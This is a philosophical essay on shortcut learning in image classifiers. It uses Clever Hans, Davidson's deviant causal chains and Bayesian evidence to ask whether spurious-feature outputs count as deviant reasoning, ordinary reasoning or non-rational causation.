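# Whether shortcut-driven model outputs are deviant reasoning or not reasoning at all

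## What is a shortcut, and what is it to have a reason?

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed, around 1904, to be able to count, add, read and tell the date. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out answers with a forefoot, most of them correct. He got them by watching his questioners, who didn't know they were giving anything away. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed his name for AI models that answer correctly by relying on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in their training data. This is now usually called shortcut learning.

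A model of this kind fails when the feature no longer predicts the right answer. This practical problem is well studied, but it is less clear whether the model's answers are bad reasoning, ordinary reasoning from an odd starting point, or not reasoning at all. That depends on what makes something a reason for an answer and not just a cause of it.

### The horse and the questioner

Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick unlikely. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men reported that they had found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that explained how Hans got his answers. He started from the premise that a horse that can work out an answer should do so whether or not the questioner knows it (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*).

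Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. In one series, someone held up a numbered card and Hans had to tap the number. Hans was right in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card, and in 98% of 42 when the questioner could see it. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that the horse's tiredness or mood could not explain the difference. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When the questioners knew the sum, he got 29 of 31 right.

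Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, so Pfungst next tested which sense he used to get it. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans tore at his lines to get a look, and in 11 of the 102 tests nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded. He was right in 89% of the 56 tests where he saw the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 (6%) where he certainly did not.

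Pfungst saw that people who had asked a question bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head without meaning to, and Hans stopped. Von Osten's jerks were so slight that even trained observers with stopwatches had trouble timing them against the horse's reaction. Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose at the wrong moments. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the horse reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort had the same result. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note, though nobody had asked a question.

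The blinders had shown only that Hans could not do without the cue, which would also be true of a horse that could add but needed encouragement. The 14 taps rule that horse out. With the cue on one side and the sum on the other, the cue decided. (Whether the jerk was in any sense the horse's own reason for stopping is a separate matter, and the percentages do not touch it.)

### Shortcut learning

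Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A decision rule here is whatever mapping from inputs to outputs a trained model ends up with. Most possible rules fail on the training examples. Some fit those examples but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on both sets of examples but fail when the data change in a systematic way, while other rules keep working.

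In their toy example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would have solved the task, since the moons were smaller as well as in different corners. The network learned position, and when the experimenters moved the shapes around, its performance fell to chance level.

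Suppose an engineer trains a classifier to detect whether a photograph shows a cow. Half of the training photographs show one. Grass appears in 90% of the cow pictures and 10% of the others, and the classifier learns to label a photograph "cow" when there is grass and "not a cow" when there is none. That rule is the shortcut. Grass is the spurious feature, because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. The cow's appearance is the target feature, the one the engineer meant the classifier to use.

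The rule scores 90% on the training pictures and about 90% on any new batch from the same source. It scores 50%, no better than chance, on a batch where grass is equally common in pictures with and without cows. It gets every picture wrong in a batch made up only of beaches with cows and meadows without cows.

Real systems have failed in much this way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example that made the cow a standard illustration in this field. An automatic labeller labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

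Training favours such rules partly because it ordinarily never specifies the task. As Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the model receives pictures and labels but no information about what makes something a member of the class. Any feature that separates the labels will reduce the error. Some features are also easier to learn than others, and Geirhos and colleagues list several factors that favour the easier ones. The most common measure of error for classifiers encourages learning to stop once a simple predictor works, and the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters favours simple functions anyway. A stretch of green is presumably easier to learn than an animal that may face any direction.

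Grass gets a tenth of the training pictures wrong, and those errors probably do sometimes push the model towards relying on the cow. But a large network can also eliminate the errors by memorising the exceptions one by one, as Steinmann and colleagues mention. And where the target feature is noisy (cows half hidden behind fences, say), the spurious feature may be the better predictor in the data at hand.

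Ordinary testing can miss this problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the test pictures often contain the same correlation as the training pictures, so accuracy stays high until the model is given a picture taken on a beach.

Reliance on shortcuts also does not seem to go away as models get larger, at least among models that match pictures to written descriptions. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared 194 of them in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. Larger models did better on a standard test of object recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. A harder test asked for the type of a car when both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could point to the wrong type. Size had almost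 no correlation (0.05) with a model's accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handled worst. Better-filtered training data helped much more than size did. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for far larger systems.

According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still lack a unified formal account of what a shortcut feature is. Existing definitions can disagree about the same case. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the answer that the target feature lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use. By this definition, grass may not count as spurious for the cow classifier. If every cow is in plain view, the look of the animal already settles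 the label, so grass adds nothing even in training. The definition fits only where the target feature leaves some doubt. Steinmann and colleagues have a looser definition that does cover grass. They call a correlation spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is not relevant to the task, and say a shortcut occurs when the model bases its decision on that correlation.

"Relevant to the task" means relevant to what somebody wanted. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. If the engineer had wanted to find pasture, the same classifier with the same internal workings would be a decent pasture detector, and a model that relied on the cows would be taking a shortcut. So calling an output shortcut-driven compares the model's rule with its designers' purpose, and doesn't imply that anything went wrong inside the model.

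### Showing that the grass did it

Researchers cannot tell from high accuracy which feature a model uses, because relying on the grass or on the cow gives the same answer for most pictures. They have to intervene, much as Pfungst did, by removing the feature, adding it where it does not belong, or swapping it while keeping everything else the same.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. They used heatmaps to show which parts of a picture contributed most to the classifier's output. For some horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. Because a heatmap only suggests where to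 look, the researchers tested the tag's effect by editing the pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". A second model, a deep neural network with similarly good scores, hardly reacted when the tag was removed. Two models can classify nearly every picture the same way while relying on different features.

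Cutting something out leaves the picture looking odd, though, and the oddness itself might change the answer. Swapping it for something else avoids some of this problem. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses pairs of pictures that show the same object at the same place and size, once against a background typical of its category and once against a random one. A further version has no natural background, to check that the result does not depend on which background the experimenters chose.

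Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) use a stricter control in *The Margin Knows the Background*. They made 23,176 composite pictures, four for each bird, changing only the background and keeping the bird, its position and its size fixed. They then compared swaps between land and water with swaps between two backgrounds of the same type. Any new background disturbs a model a little, so the comparison isolates the extra disturbance from changing the type. They found that the background shifted the models' margin, which is the gap between the scores of the winning answer and the runner-up.

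This result is weaker than it may sound, because a background can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. To support the claim that a feature determined the answer, we would want the answer to flip when that feature changes and stay the same when the target feature changes. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests both by showing models the object alone on a blank background, and then the spurious cue without the object.

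In the full procedure for the cow classifier, a tester would paste the same cow, at the same size and in the same spot, first on a meadow and then on a beach. The answer would change from "cow" to "not a cow". The tester would then replace the cow on the meadow with a tractor, and the answer would still be "cow". These results would leave little doubt that the grass caused the answer, in the sense that changing the grass and nothing else changes the answer.

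### Reasons and causes

People would naturally say that the model answered "cow" *because of* the grass, or even that grass was *the reason* it answered "cow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes several meanings of "reason", and one example is enough to show them.

A man is hoovering at seven in the morning. The carpet is filthy and he will have no time later. These facts count in favour of hoovering now, and would do so even if he had never thought about them. Philosophers call such considerations normative reasons. His motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which he acts, is that the noise will annoy his neighbour, and it is not a good one. He has also had four cups of coffee, without which he would not be hoovering. The coffee is a mere cause. It helps to explain why he is hoovering, but it doesn't count in favour of hoovering,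 and he is not acting in the light of it.

One fact can be both a normative and a motivating reason, as when someone does the right thing because of what makes it right. A motivating reason can also rest on a mistake. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful. Some philosophers would call this only an apparent reason. So grass need not be a good reason to be the model's motivating reason.

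The removal test gives the same result for both causes of the man's hoovering. He would stop if the coffee were taken away, and he would also stop if the neighbour moved to another town, yet only one of these was his reason. Every experiment with tags, birds and backgrounds described above has the same limitation. These experiments establish causes, sometimes very convincingly, and a motivating reason may well be a cause too, but they cannot by themselves show which causes are reasons.

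Most accounts of acting for a reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require the person to know or believe the consideration that is their reason. The man has to think that the noise will annoy his neighbour. Many philosophers add that he must see this as counting in favour of what he does. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone who turns on radios out of a brute disposition, without seeing anything in favour of doing so, and such a person does not seem to be acting for a reason. Others find the added condition too strong, because animals and small children may act for reasons without having any notion of one thing counting in favour of another.

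Although all of this concerns actions, and an output label is not obviously an action, there can be reasons for things other than actions. An upcoming election can be a reason to register as a voter and also a reason to be afraid, and a consideration can likewise be a reason to believe something or to give a particular answer. But a model may not be able to have reasons. People dispute whether AI models have beliefs or make anything that counts as a decision, and someone who thinks they do neither will say that the coffee is the right comparison for every output a model produces, including the correct ones.

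If the grass that caused the answer "cow" was also the model's reason for giving it, the model reasoned in the ordinary way from a reason its designers did not expect. If it was not, there are two possibilities. The model may have had a reason that caused the answer, but in a way that kept the answer from being given for that reason, which philosophers call deviance. Or the grass may have caused the answer as the coffee affected the man, with no reason involved.

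## What would make a shortcut-driven output deviant reasoning?

A man who hoovers at seven in the morning to annoy his neighbour may also know that the carpet is filthy and want it clean. He then has a good reason to hoover, but it isn't why he does it. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a reason someone has is the reason for which they act only if it causes the action. Deviance is the best-known difficulty for this view.

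### Davidson's climber

Davidson thought a reason for acting consists of two mental states. One is a "pro attitude", which can be anything from a sense of duty to a passing whim. The other is a belief that the action is of a kind the attitude favours. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, gives the example of someone who flips a switch because they want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will light it.

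Many philosophers of the time held that such a pair explains an action by showing what made it sensible, and that causes have no place in this kind of explanation. But the hoovering man has two pairs, one about the carpet and one about the neighbour, and each makes sense of what he does. On Davidson's view, we have to appeal to causes to say which pair explains his action.

When he wrote this, Davidson believed that someone could spell out, without circularity, *how* a reason has to cause an action. By 1973 he despaired of it. His example was a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens, though he never chose to let go. The same want and belief would have explained his letting go if he had done it on purpose.

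Putting a stronger mental state in the chain doesn't rule out deviance. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber could form a definite intention to let go and only then lose control of his hands. Davidson could say only that the reason has to cause the action "in the right way".

In another of Davidson's examples, things go wrong later, after the agent has acted intentionally. A gunman deliberately shoots at a man he wants to kill and misses widely, but the shot stampedes some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Mele (1987) reports in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* that Myles Brand called this kind of problem consequential waywardness. Brand called a problem between someone's mental states and their behaviour, as with the climber, antecedential waywardness. Only the antecedential kind matters here, because what happens after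 a model's output, such as a user misreading it, has no bearing on whether the model reasoned. Since an image classifier makes no bodily movements, we should look for waywardness between its having a reason and its arriving at a verdict.

### The angry juror

A carer is on trial for stealing from an old woman. A juror sees bank records that trace the money to the carer's account and understands that they point to guilt. The records also make her furious, and she votes guilty out of fury before weighing anything. If they had left her calm, she would still have been undecided, because she hadn't yet considered the defence's claim that the money was a loan. She would also have voted guilty without the records if a photograph of the victim in tears had made her just as furious.

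The case has four parts:

1. She has a reason, the records.
2. The reason favours the outcome, a vote of guilty.
3. The reason causes the outcome.
4. The outcome is not based on the reason, which means that she doesn't vote guilty *for* that reason.

Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) describes the same pattern for beliefs in general. A reason can cause a belief by such a strange or indirect path that the belief is not based on it. Strong emotion, glitches in the brain and wandering thoughts can all produce such a path, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*.

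Two other jurors look similar but are not deviant. One, in Turri's *Believing For a Reason*, followed the whole trial and has impeccable reasons to think the defendant guilty, but disregards them and believes it because a coin came up heads. Her reasons support her belief but don't cause it, so part 3 is missing.

The other juror is probably more common in real courtrooms. Her anger makes the prosecution's evidence look stronger to her than it is, and she then decides by the evidence as she sees it. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (Phalen, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 2,041 mock jurors in civil cases. Those with stronger negative emotions towards the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence and less with the defence's, even though that evidence had nothing to do with the defendant's behaviour. They also found the defendant liable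 more often. The researchers measured these emotions rather than inducing them, so some of the influence may run the other way. A juror like this weighs the evidence badly, but she still bases her verdict on that weighing, so part 4 is missing and hers is ordinary bad reasoning.

Philosophers have proposed many conditions to exclude the deviant cases. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, sorts the conditions for action by whether they require the causation to be immediate, finely sensitive to what the agent intends, sustained throughout, an exercise of the agent's abilities, or reliable. All of them start from a mental state of the right sort to explain the outcome, and concern whether it caused that outcome in the right way. This common feature matters more for the question about shortcuts than which condition is right.

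### No reason, no deviance

Suppose now that the juror sleeps through the evidence and votes guilty because she is furious about a parking ticket. This is a terrible way to reach a verdict, but the evidence played no part, so it can't have led her there by a wrong route.

The cow classifier from earlier, which answers "cow" when there is grass in the picture, may be in the same position. The argument would go like this:

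- An answer is deviant reasoning only if a reason the model has is among its causes.
- The grass is not a reason the model has for answering "cow".
- No other reason the model has is among the causes of the answer.
- So the answer is not deviant reasoning.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to call the answer deviant has to reject a premise.

One could object to the requirement of a reason on the grounds that causal chains can be deviant even where nobody has reasons. Keil mentions a case from the theory of perception, due to the philosopher David Lewis, in which the scene in front of someone causes a hallucination that happens to match it. The person does not see the scene, although it caused the matching experience. A scene is not anybody's *reason* for having an experience, so deviance as such can't require reasons.

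That seems right, but it gives us deviant seeing, not deviant reasoning. In each case, the cause produces its effect without standing in the right relation to it (being seen, being the reason for an action, being the basis of a belief). Even if a classifier is more like an eye than a juror, the cow classifier wouldn't fit Lewis's case. There the scene causes the matching experience, but if the grass alone produces the classifier's answer, the cow didn't cause it by any route.

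The literature on belief also has looser cases. In an example by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, believes that he sees her, gets rattled, and spills hot tea on his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause this belief but was never a reason for it. If this counts as deviance, part 2 of the juror's case is optional, and the argument's opening premise must be weakened to require only that some state of the right general kind, such as a belief, be among the causes. Someone who calls the classifier's output deviant reasoning could then try to find a belief about grass in the classifier. I don't think the choice of word matters much, but the looser usage loses the useful distinction between a supporting connection that went wrong, as between the records and the juror's verdict,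 and the absence of any such connection, as between the beliefs about Sylvia and the leg.

Di Nucci instead suggests that the climber's case strikes us as deviant because the climber has lost control. This is a problem for Davidson's theory, but it doesn't obviously support calling the classifier deviant. One can lose control of how one's reasons lead to an answer only if one had that control before, and nothing about the classifier suggests that it ever controlled whether grass or cows determined its answers.

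The premise about grass is the one people are most likely to dispute, and whether a spurious feature can be a reason at all needs a longer discussion. But rejecting this premise does not make the output deviant reasoning. If the grass is the model's reason for answering "cow", and it causes the answer in the way reasons normally do, then the model has reasoned from the grass to "cow" without any deviance. Similarly, a farmhand who thinks that only cows graze in a certain valley might conclude from a trampled meadow there that cows have been through. His reason may be poor, but he did reach his conclusion for that reason. For the model's output to be deviant reasoning, the grass would have to be a reason and also cause the answer in an abnormal way.

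The remaining premise, that no other reason is at work, is partly empirical and may be false for many real models. The obvious candidate is a reason drawn from the target feature, the animal's appearance. The swaps described earlier, replacing the cow with a tractor and the meadow with a beach, give some evidence about this. If only the meadow swap changes the answer, the cow's appearance made no difference to which answer came out, though it may still have raised the score for "cow". A classifier might also contain a part that responds to the appearance of cows but does not affect the label. This would be like the reasons that Turri's juror has but does not use.

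The philosopher Keith Lehrer did not accept that idle reasons are irrelevant. He imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent only because of his faith in the cards, although he has also found a complicated proof of it. Lehrer thought the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge, and on that view a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, found this unconvincing for a lawyer who really does go by the cards alone. Even if Lehrer is right, his lawyer at least recognises that the proof is a proof, while an unconnected cow detector inside a network comes with no such recognition.

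### Six possible verdicts

The choice between deviant reasoning and no reasoning leaves out some possibilities. We need to ask separately whether the grass is a reason the model has and whether a reason drawn from the cow helps cause the answer. Such a reason may contribute properly, by a wrong route, or not at all.

| Does a reason drawn from the cow help to cause the answer? | If the grass is a reason the model has | If the grass is not a reason the model has |
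|---|---|---|
| Yes, properly | Ordinary reasoning from two reasons, one of them unexpected | Mixed causation: reasoning from the cow, plus a push from the grass |
| Yes, but by a wrong route | Mixed: ordinary reasoning from the grass, deviance on the way from the cow | Deviant reasoning |
| No | Ordinary reasoning from an unexpected reason | Non-rational causation |

The middle column rests on the assumption that the grass, where it is a reason, leads to the answer in the way a reason should. If the grass were the model's reason but led to the answer only through some internal equivalent of the juror's fury, the model would be reasoning deviantly from an unexpected reason. So deviance is possible in either column, and knowing whether the grass is a reason is not enough to establish it.

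Each verdict applies to a single output, so the same model can receive different verdicts on different inputs. A model's score for a sharp photograph of a cow in a meadow may depend on both the cow and the grass, while its score for a blurred one may depend on the grass alone. Sahoo and colleagues tested bird classifiers whose margin shifted when only the background changed. If a bird's appearance can be a reason for a model at all, these could well be cases of mixed causation, because the bird might determine which answer wins while the water behind it affects the margin.

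People's judgments can also have mixed causes. A juror may convict on the evidence but be more certain than she should be because she is angry. She reasoned to the verdict, but some of her confidence came from anger, so it would be odd to insist that she either reasoned or didn't.

### Mental causes that are not reasons

The bottom right cell covers more than one kind of case. In 1982 Davidson returned to mental causes that are not reasons for what they cause, this time to explain irrationality. In his example, a young man wishes he had well-turned calves, and the wish makes him believe that he has them. The wish is a mental state that causes the belief, and it gives him a reason to *want* the belief, since having it would please him, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

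Davidson contrasted this with causes outside the mind. A bird flying past may cause someone to believe that a bird is flying past, or to believe mistakenly that an aeroplane is. In either case, the bird's role gives us no grounds to call the person irrational, because a bird, unlike another belief, can't support or fail to support a belief. Davidson's irrationality needs a cause with content, one that is about something and so is a candidate for being a reason.

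A patch of green pixels is like the bird. The classifier may also contain something like the young man's wish, an internal state about grass that produces the answer "cow" without supporting it. Whether it does depends on what its internal states represent. Even such a state would not be enough to make the answer irrational. Davidson's own counterexample was remembering a name by humming a tune. The tune in one's head is a mental cause of remembering the name but not a reason for it, and remembering a name this way is not irrational. If the classifier moves from grass to "cow" by mere association, it may be arational in the same way.

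Like the wish that causes the belief about the calves, the angry juror's fury is a mental cause that does not support what it produces. But her fury comes from the bank records, which do support the verdict, while the wish comes from nothing that bears on the young man's legs. The juror's chain of causes therefore starts with a real reason, but a later link fails to pass on that reason's support.

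Davidson found it puzzling that, within a single mind, a mental state could cause another without being a reason for it. Between two minds, this can easily happen. For example, someone might grow a beautiful flower because they wish a neighbour would come into the garden, and the neighbour, who knows nothing of the wish, comes in to look at the flower. The wish caused the visit but was not the neighbour's reason for it. Davidson proposed that one mind can have partly independent divisions, each fairly rational within itself, that affect one another in this merely causal way. It is easy to imagine the stages of a neural network doing the same.

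### A model that would be deviant

Suppose a company trains a three-stage model to check whether steel beams will carry a given load. The first stage correctly calculates whether the beam holds or fails. The second turns the result into an internal draft report. The designers trained this stage on reports by human engineers, who hedge when they have bad news, so the result "fails" produces a draft full of "may" and "it would appear". The third stage takes in the draft and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The designers meant it to use the result stated in the draft. But hedging went with bad results in nearly all the training drafts and was easier to learn, so the third stage's output depends only on the hedging.

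The input describes a beam that is too thin. The first stage computes "fails", the draft is hedged, and the hedging causes the output "unsafe".

If a calculated result can be a reason that a model has, this case has all four parts of the juror's case. The model has a reason, the reason favours the answer "unsafe", and it causes that answer, but only through its effect on the tone of a draft, just as the bank records worked only through their effect on the juror's temper. The output is also shortcut-driven in the full sense, because the hedging is a spurious feature and the third stage will fail as soon as someone retrains the second stage to write plainly.

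The beam model would usually be right, but that doesn't show that its reasoning isn't deviant. Mele describes a test-taker whose pencil slips to an unintended letter, which happens to be the correct answer. The beam model is far more reliable than such a slip, but its reliability depends on a habit in how engineers write.

The experiments that expose the cow classifier would not expose this model. If a tester makes the beam thicker and changes nothing else, the output correctly switches to "safe". To find the fault, the tester has to edit the model's intermediate draft. Removing the hedges from a draft that says the beam fails would change the output to "safe", and adding hedges to a draft that says the beam holds would change it to "unsafe".

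In the beam model, the spurious feature is an *effect* of the reason. The grass, by contrast, was in the photograph before the classifier did anything, as was the source tag that let a classifier identify the horse pictures studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues. A spurious feature that comes with the input is present alongside the target feature and competes with it. It can't be a deviant step between the target feature and the answer unless the model's response to the target feature somehow acts through it. So I expect true deviance to be uncommon among the standard examples of shortcut learning, and more likely in systems where one stage works on another's output.

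A good objection to calling even the beam model deviant is that hedging may simply be how this model passes its result along. The nerve impulses that raise an arm do not resemble the decision to raise it, and stimulating the nerve directly could raise the arm without a decision, but we don't conclude from this that all arm-raising is deviant.

### What does a deviant chain deviate from?

Keil thinks philosophers have been so busy trying to exclude deviant chains that they have seldom asked what such chains deviate *from*. They don't deviate from the laws of nature, which the climber's nerves and muscles followed throughout. Keil compares them to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them.

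This counts against the philosopher Alvin Goldman's proposal to leave the details of normal causation to neurophysiologists. Keil replies that physiologists cannot look for what the deviant cases have in common until someone has sorted the cases, and that sorting them requires words like "intended". Something similar must hold for researchers who trace the computations inside a neural network. They could find the link from hedging to "unsafe" and measure its strength, but this would not settle whether the link is a code or a deviation.

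On Keil's own account, whether a causal chain is deviant depends on what the agent says afterwards. The gunman intended to kill his victim, and his plan included nothing about pigs, so the pigs didn't contradict it. An intention leaves most details open, much as Flaubert's novel doesn't specify whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder. The gunman can say only after the event that he didn't mean to do it like *that*. On this view, the chain deviates from the course of events that would have matched his intention once he has filled in the missing detail.

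This works well for shootings but less well for verdicts, because people seldom intend to reach a belief by a particular route. Even if the juror later defends her fury as the only decent response to such a crime, her approval of how she reached the verdict doesn't mean she based it on the bank records. The beam model has no intention to fill in unless someone has already credited it with intentions.

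So the standard has to come from somewhere else, because calling a chain deviant presupposes some norm for the process. One candidate is the designers' purpose. The beam model is deviant by that standard, since its designers meant the third stage to read the result. But so are the cow classifier and a thermometer that someone wired backwards, and falling short of what a designer wanted is not the same as giving an answer that strays from one's reasons. The training process is no better as a candidate. It rewarded correct outputs however they were produced, so neither model has deviated by that standard.

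A more promising norm belongs to reasoning itself. An answer given for a reason should depend on what the reason supports, not on some side effect of having it. The juror violates this norm whatever she or anyone else intended. The beam model violates it too, if the hedging is a side effect. Hedging in engineers' reports also varies with the writer's caution and with how politely the client asked. If the drafts pick up these variations, the third stage is responding to things that have nothing to do with the beam. If instead the hedging tracked only the result, and training had shaped the second stage to use it for that purpose, I think the objection would succeed, because the hedging would be a code and the model would be reporting its result in an unusual way.

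Yashin reaches a related conclusion about brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn a person's brain activity into commands for a machine. Even if two interfaces work equally well, a malfunction may count as deviance in one but not the other, depending on what is part of the system that enables the action. Yashin thinks we don't need to ask what belongs to that system for bodily movements, but it is essential to ask for actions through a machine. The beam model raises the same issue, since the verdict depends on whether the draft is part of the system that does the reasoning or only an output of that system.

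A norm without a reason, however, is not enough to make an output deviant reasoning. Someone could set a norm that a classifier should answer "cow" because of cows, and the cow classifier would violate it. But it would violate it in the way a stopped clock violates the norm that clocks should show the time, and nobody would say that the clock had reasoned badly, only that it was faulty.

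## Can a spurious feature be a reason at all?

The argument that the cow classifier's answer is not deviant reasoning assumes that the grass is not a reason the classifier has for answering "cow". Many people will dispute this premise. People often believe and do things for poor reasons, so pointing out that grass is a poor guide to cows does not establish the premise.

### Bad reasons are still reasons

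In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh describes Mike, who believes his lottery ticket will win because a psychic told him so. The psychic's prediction doesn't count in favour of the belief, but it is still Mike's reason for holding it. Singh contrasts him with Jenny, who believes that vaccines cause autism because she thinks 95% of scientists say so. Jenny is wrong about what scientists say, whereas Mike is right about what the psychic said but wrong to think it supports his belief.

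If grass is the classifier's reason, its mistake is at worst like Mike's, because the grass really is in the picture. The grass therefore poses no problem for philosophers who hold that every reason is a fact, as Alvarez (2018) does in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, although Jenny's case is awkward for them.

Alvarez has also suggested that some bad reasons are not reasons at all. If someone stabs a man because they dislike his shoes, it sounds right to say they had no reason to stab him. Singh replies that this only means nothing counted in favour of the stabbing. The attacker still acted on their dislike of the shoes, and if that didn't qualify as a motivating reason, nobody could ever act for a bad reason.

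### When grass is evidence

The grass was a much better guide than the psychic, at least during training. Suppose there were 2,000 training pictures, half of them with a cow. Grass appears in 900 of the cow pictures and 100 of the others. So 900 of the 1,000 pictures with grass show a cow, and someone who knows only that a picture has grass should be 90% confident that it shows a cow.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to apply elsewhere. It multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Half the pictures show cows, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. After seeing grass, the odds are 9 to 1, a 90% probability that the picture shows a cow.

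| Pictures | Grass when there is a cow | Grass when there is no cow | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a cow before and after seeing grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% → 90% |
| Grass equally common with and without cows | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% → 50% |
| Cows on beaches, meadows without cows | 0% | 100% | 0 | 50% → 0% |
| As in training, but only 1 picture in 100 has a cow | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1% → about 8% |

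With a ratio of 1, grass provides no evidence about cows, and anyone who relies on it is guessing. In the last row, grass is still evidence, since it makes a cow about eight times as likely as before. But a classifier that keeps answering "cow" whenever it gets grass gives that evidence too much weight and will be wrong in eleven cases out of twelve.

So the grass was evidence in one setting but not in another. People can be misled in the same way. Someone who moves to Bulgaria, where a nod can mean no, may keep taking nods for agreement. A nod was good evidence at home and is now misleading, but in both countries it is their reason for thinking that someone has agreed.

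The 90% figure assumes that one knows only that there is grass. The classifier receives the whole picture, so it has better evidence than it uses. A person who did this would deserve criticism for ignoring the cow, but we would be criticising how they reasoned.

### Spurious relative to a purpose

The pictures a classifier will be used on determine whether grass is evidence for its label. Grass is spurious only relative to what the engineer wanted the network to detect, since the same network would have worked reasonably well as a pasture detector.

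A reason is a reason for someone, and it isn't obvious that the engineer's purpose affects what can be a reason for the classifier. A feature is spurious relative to that purpose, so its being spurious doesn't settle whether it can be the classifier's reason. It may only show that the classifier and the engineer disagree about which features to use, if a classifier can disagree at all.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines precisely how a feature's usefulness depends on the data. It treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each picture, and calls the feature useful to the extent that this number correlates with the correct label. For example, grass can count as +1 and no grass as −1, with the label "cow" as +1 and "not a cow" as −1. The product of the two numbers is +1 in 90% of the training pictures and −1 in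 the rest, so it averages 0.8. The average is 0 where grass is equally common with and without cows, and −1 where all the cows are on beaches. Ordinary training responds only to usefulness in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

Their experiment used adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier changes its answer. The researchers started with a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They might take a picture of a dog, change its pixels slightly until a trained classifier answered "cat", and then relabel the picture "cat". They did this for the whole training set, choosing the new categories at random. To a person, the result looks like a collection of mislabelled pictures. The researchers then trained a new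 classifier on it and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The classifier trained on slightly altered photographs with new labels got 63.3% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would then get ordinary photographs systematically wrong, but this one still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must have contained something that also goes with cats in ordinary photographs, even though people can't see it.

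By the Bayesian test, these invisible patterns are evidence, and it would be odd to deny that they could be anyone's reason merely because people don't use them. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that they were much less useful under other ways of training, such as having a network fill in missing patches of a picture. On the same collection of photographs, networks that learned only from the invisible patterns kept as little as 31% of the accuracy that full pictures gave, while those that learned only from the visible features kept at least 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The patterns are still evidence, but narrow evidence, in the way that a car's number plate can be used to find out who owns the car but not how it runs.

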